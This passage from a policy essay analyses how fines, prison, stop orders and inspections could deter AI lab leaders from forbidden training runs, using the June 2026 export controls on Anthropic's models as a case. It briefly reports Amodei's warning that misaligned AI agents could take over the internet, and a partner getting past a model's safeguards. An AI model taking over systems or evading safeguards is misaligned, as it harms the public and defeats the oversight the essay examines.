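Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law also allows a company to reimburse an officer for legal fees, fines, settlements and judgments if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. In a criminal case, he must also have had no reasonable cause to believe his conduct was unlawful. An executive who knowingly trained a model past a numerical limit would fail that test, so his company could not lawfully pay his fine. One who broke a vague ban on superintelligence might pass it even if convicted, because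 a conviction alone does not settle whether he had reasonable cause to believe he was breaking the law.

Even an executive who eventually fails the test can have the company pay his lawyers during the case, if he promises to repay the money. Delaware also lets companies buy insurance against liabilities that the companies themselves could not reimburse.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars a company from paying, directly or indirectly, a fine that a court imposes on one of its officers for foreign bribery. An AI law could copy that rule, but it would make little difference to a billionaire, who can pay the fine himself.

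### Companies that could not pay for a disaster

If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be nobody left to prosecute, as Hernández pointed out. After a smaller disaster, prosecutors could still charge someone, but the defendant might not have enough money to pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause.

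Suppose a safeguard costs k and lowers the chance of a harm L by an amount r. The public benefits if k < r × L. But a company with assets A cannot lose more than A, so if it cares only about money it buys the safeguard only if

k < r × (the smaller of L and A)

In September, Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the harm, L, is $300 billion and the lab responsible could pay $80 billion, about what Anthropic raised when it went public. A safeguard that lowers the risk by one percentage point is then worth $3 billion to the public but only $0.8 billion to the lab, so the lab doesn't buy it if it costs $2 billion. A listed lab may be worth far more than its cash, but its share price would probably collapse after such a disaster, when victims needed the money.

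Shavell showed that judgment-proof companies also take on too many dangerous activities and have too little reason to insure themselves. In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he gave inability to pay as one reason for governments to regulate a danger in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei rejects the claim that "liability is enough alone to ensure safety" and asks for regulation in addition to existing liability.

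Prison sentences have a similar limit, because nobody can serve more than a lifetime. A committed leader values his lab's chance of winning more than his own freedom, so officials can make a stronger threat if they can take that chance away.

### Stop orders as a deterrent

The leader in the example would give up 20 years of freedom for a 5-percentage-point increase in his lab's chance of leading, and the breach he is considering would raise that chance by 1 point. Officials who catch him might also issue a stop order that blocks the lab's training or releases long enough to lower that chance by 10 points. In that case, a 10 percent risk of being caught would lower it by 1 point on average, which cancels the gain from the breach even without a prison sentence.

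The 20-year sentence costs him the equivalent of another 5 points. If everyone who is caught faces both sanctions, he breaks even when

1 = p × (10 + 5)

so a chance of about 7 percent is enough to deter him.

A stop order can deter even the most committed leader because it takes away the same thing he gains from the breach. How likely the order must be to deter him therefore does not depend on how much freedom he would sacrifice. The table has the same rows as the earlier one and shows how likely punishment must be to deter him.

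| Points for which he would give 20 years | 20 years in prison alone | Stop order alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 1 | none | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | none | 10% | 9.5% |

Adding prison to a stop order makes a large difference in the top row and almost none in the bottom row. Legislators who do not know which row an executive fits have a reason to use both.

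Officials can also impose a stop order in fewer steps than a prison sentence. In Nagin's illustration, an offender has a 30 percent chance of being detected but only a 12 percent chance of being punished. At those odds, the leader in the example would expect to lose 0.6 points from prison alone (12 percent of 5), which is less than he gains from the breach. He would expect to lose 3 points if a stop order followed every detection (30 percent of 10). Even if judges set aside half of the orders, he would expect to lose 1.5 points, so he would obey. If he broke the rule anyway, the order would still halt the training run.

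The Sanders-Casar bill contains several sanctions of this kind. Its proposed AI department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026) explains that forfeiture would be used to eliminate the systems and equipment involved in a violation, and that companies could appeal. Losing chips would hurt a lab for longer than a blocked release, because the lab would have fewer left to train its next model.

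According to Teknófilo, the bill's 10-year industry ban applies only to people without decision-making roles. A committed leader might fear the ban at least as much as a prison term of the same length, since both would take him away from the work. But if he expected the lab to succeed without him, neither would harm the mission much.

### The order of June 2026

The US government has blocked a leading lab's models before. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

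The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States (IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*). Anthropic said this effectively required it to disable Fable 5 for everyone. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

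Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasons. It called the flaw narrow and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", CBS News reported. So at least one frontier lab has obeyed a stop order it thought was mistaken, at considerable commercial cost.

But the episode is weak evidence about committed leaders. Wilful violations of American export controls carry up to 20 years in prison under a 2018 law, so Anthropic's executives may have been worried about themselves as well as the lab. They also could not have secretly kept running a product with hundreds of millions of users.

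The order was also too short to test their commitment. In the earlier example, a two-week delay set the lab back 0.1 points, so an 18-day delay would set it back about 0.13. The breach gains 1 point, so an order that short would not deter the executive even if he were certain to receive it. It would have to last long enough for rivals to overtake his lab.

Nobody knows how long that would take. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He made this estimate while defending the company's record. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a later six-week delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

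### Rivals who are still free to train

In the example so far, the leader loses 1 point by obeying a minor rule. He would lose 10 points by obeying a ban on his next model if his rivals ignored it. A stop order that took 10 points from him would then deter him only if he were certain to be caught. If the ban also held back his rivals, he might lose only 1 point by obeying, and a 10 percent chance of being caught would again be enough to deter him.

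The June order applied to only one company. Critics said it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI also slowed down, limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked the government "picking the customers". The administration could therefore restrain two American rivals within weeks, but it had no such power over a lab in China.

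In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose an international agreement to make a ban bind foreign rivals. Both work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The agreement would take effect only after enough countries had joined, so no country would have to stop first and trust the others to follow. Countries would monitor each other, and any that broke the agreement could face export controls, tariffs or a trade embargo.

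Those penalties would fall on a whole economy rather than on the lab, so a foreign executive would feel them only if his government passed the pressure on to him. IFP, an American think tank, more modestly recommends that Washington use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways to verify what each side does.

### Finding the training run before it ends

An order to stop training has no effect once the training has finished. Suppose the leader has a 30 percent chance of being caught, but two thirds of discoveries come after the model is complete, when he loses nothing. His chance of losing 10 points falls to 10 percent, so his expected loss is 1 point, which only just cancels his gain from disobeying. If officials could still block the finished model's release, and he lost 2 points when they did, his expected loss would rise to 1.4 points and he would obey.

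Outsiders currently have little chance of noticing a training run in time. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next model or will see the day training begins. Anthropic mentioned the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would have carried legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes the schedule changed in some way. But if outsiders can't confirm that a run was postponed, they can't easily find one that began in secret.

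Noahpinion makes the same point about research, warning that AI could speed up its own development with little notice to the government because much of the best information stays inside companies.

Embedded evaluators could narrow that gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but thezvi says neither gives them an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts written assessments, and accuses Anthropic of preparing one safety framework to satisfy California's law while actually using another. An inspector who saw only the first might miss a breach of the second, though records of computing use would be harder to fake than written assessments.

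Computing use is also becoming a less reliable sign of a violation. Leahy and Alfour cite AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73, a nearly 600-fold drop. If efficiency keeps improving, a lab could eventually train a forbidden model without exceeding a fixed limit on computing operations. The Sanders-Casar bill would adjust its limit every year, according to Teknófilo, but a regulator would have to guess how much each lab's methods had improved.

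### A leader who expects to win first

A stop order threatens a lab's future, so it loses its force if the leader thinks the next model will decide the race. Suppose he puts his lab's chance of winning at 30 percent if he obeys and 50 percent if he secretly trains the model. If officials catch him in time, they shut the lab down and its chance falls to zero. He breaks the rule if

50 × (1 − p) > 30

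which is true whenever p is below 40 percent. Adding the 20-year sentence, worth 5 points to him, lowers the threshold only to about 36 percent. At Nagin's 30 percent he would gamble, even though he faces the loss of his lab and most of his remaining working life.

A leader would also gamble on escaping detection if he underestimated the inspectors. If the chance of discovery were 60 percent but he thought it was 20 percent, he would act on the lower figure. Regulators could correct his estimate by publishing the breaches they find, though this would also show other labs how inspectors detected them.

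A leader in this position is easier to stop than to deter. An inspector who finds the training run halfway through can have it shut down, whatever the leader hoped to gain. A law could also make the gamble less attractive by letting officials disable or confiscate a forbidden model after it is finished, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. But that power will do little to deter a leader who expects the model to put him beyond the government's reach.

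### The enforcement record that would settle the question

No regulator has yet caught a frontier lab in a forbidden training run. Once one does, the most useful record of each breach would give the dates when the run began, someone outside the company noticed, officials issued an order, the lab obeyed, and the model was, or would have been, complete. It would also show whether a judge suspended the order, whether anyone went to prison, and who ultimately paid the fines.

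The most informative case would be an order that stopped a lab's next model for several months while at least one rival could continue. If the lab obeyed at once, the order would have worked on that company. If other labs then became more careful without being ordered to, that would be evidence of deterrence. But if inspectors kept finding training runs only after they had finished, the leaders who gambled on winning before they were punished would have been right about their chances.

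Comparing how companies respond to European and American orders could help separate executives' fear of prison from their fear of harm to the lab. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market but cannot imprison an executive. If a company obeyed European orders as quickly as American orders backed by the threat of prison, that threat would seem to add little deterrence. The comparison would be rough, because losing European customers doesn't stop a lab from training models.

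Regulators could measure their chance of detecting a breach without waiting for a real one. They could arrange with a lab's board to start some harmless large training runs, such as scientific models the lab wanted anyway, and not tell the inspectors. If inspectors found eight of 20 runs before the runs finished, the estimated chance of detection would be 40 percent, the threshold for the leader in the last example. With only 20 runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent, and a leader trying to hide a run would probably be harder to catch than a cooperating board.
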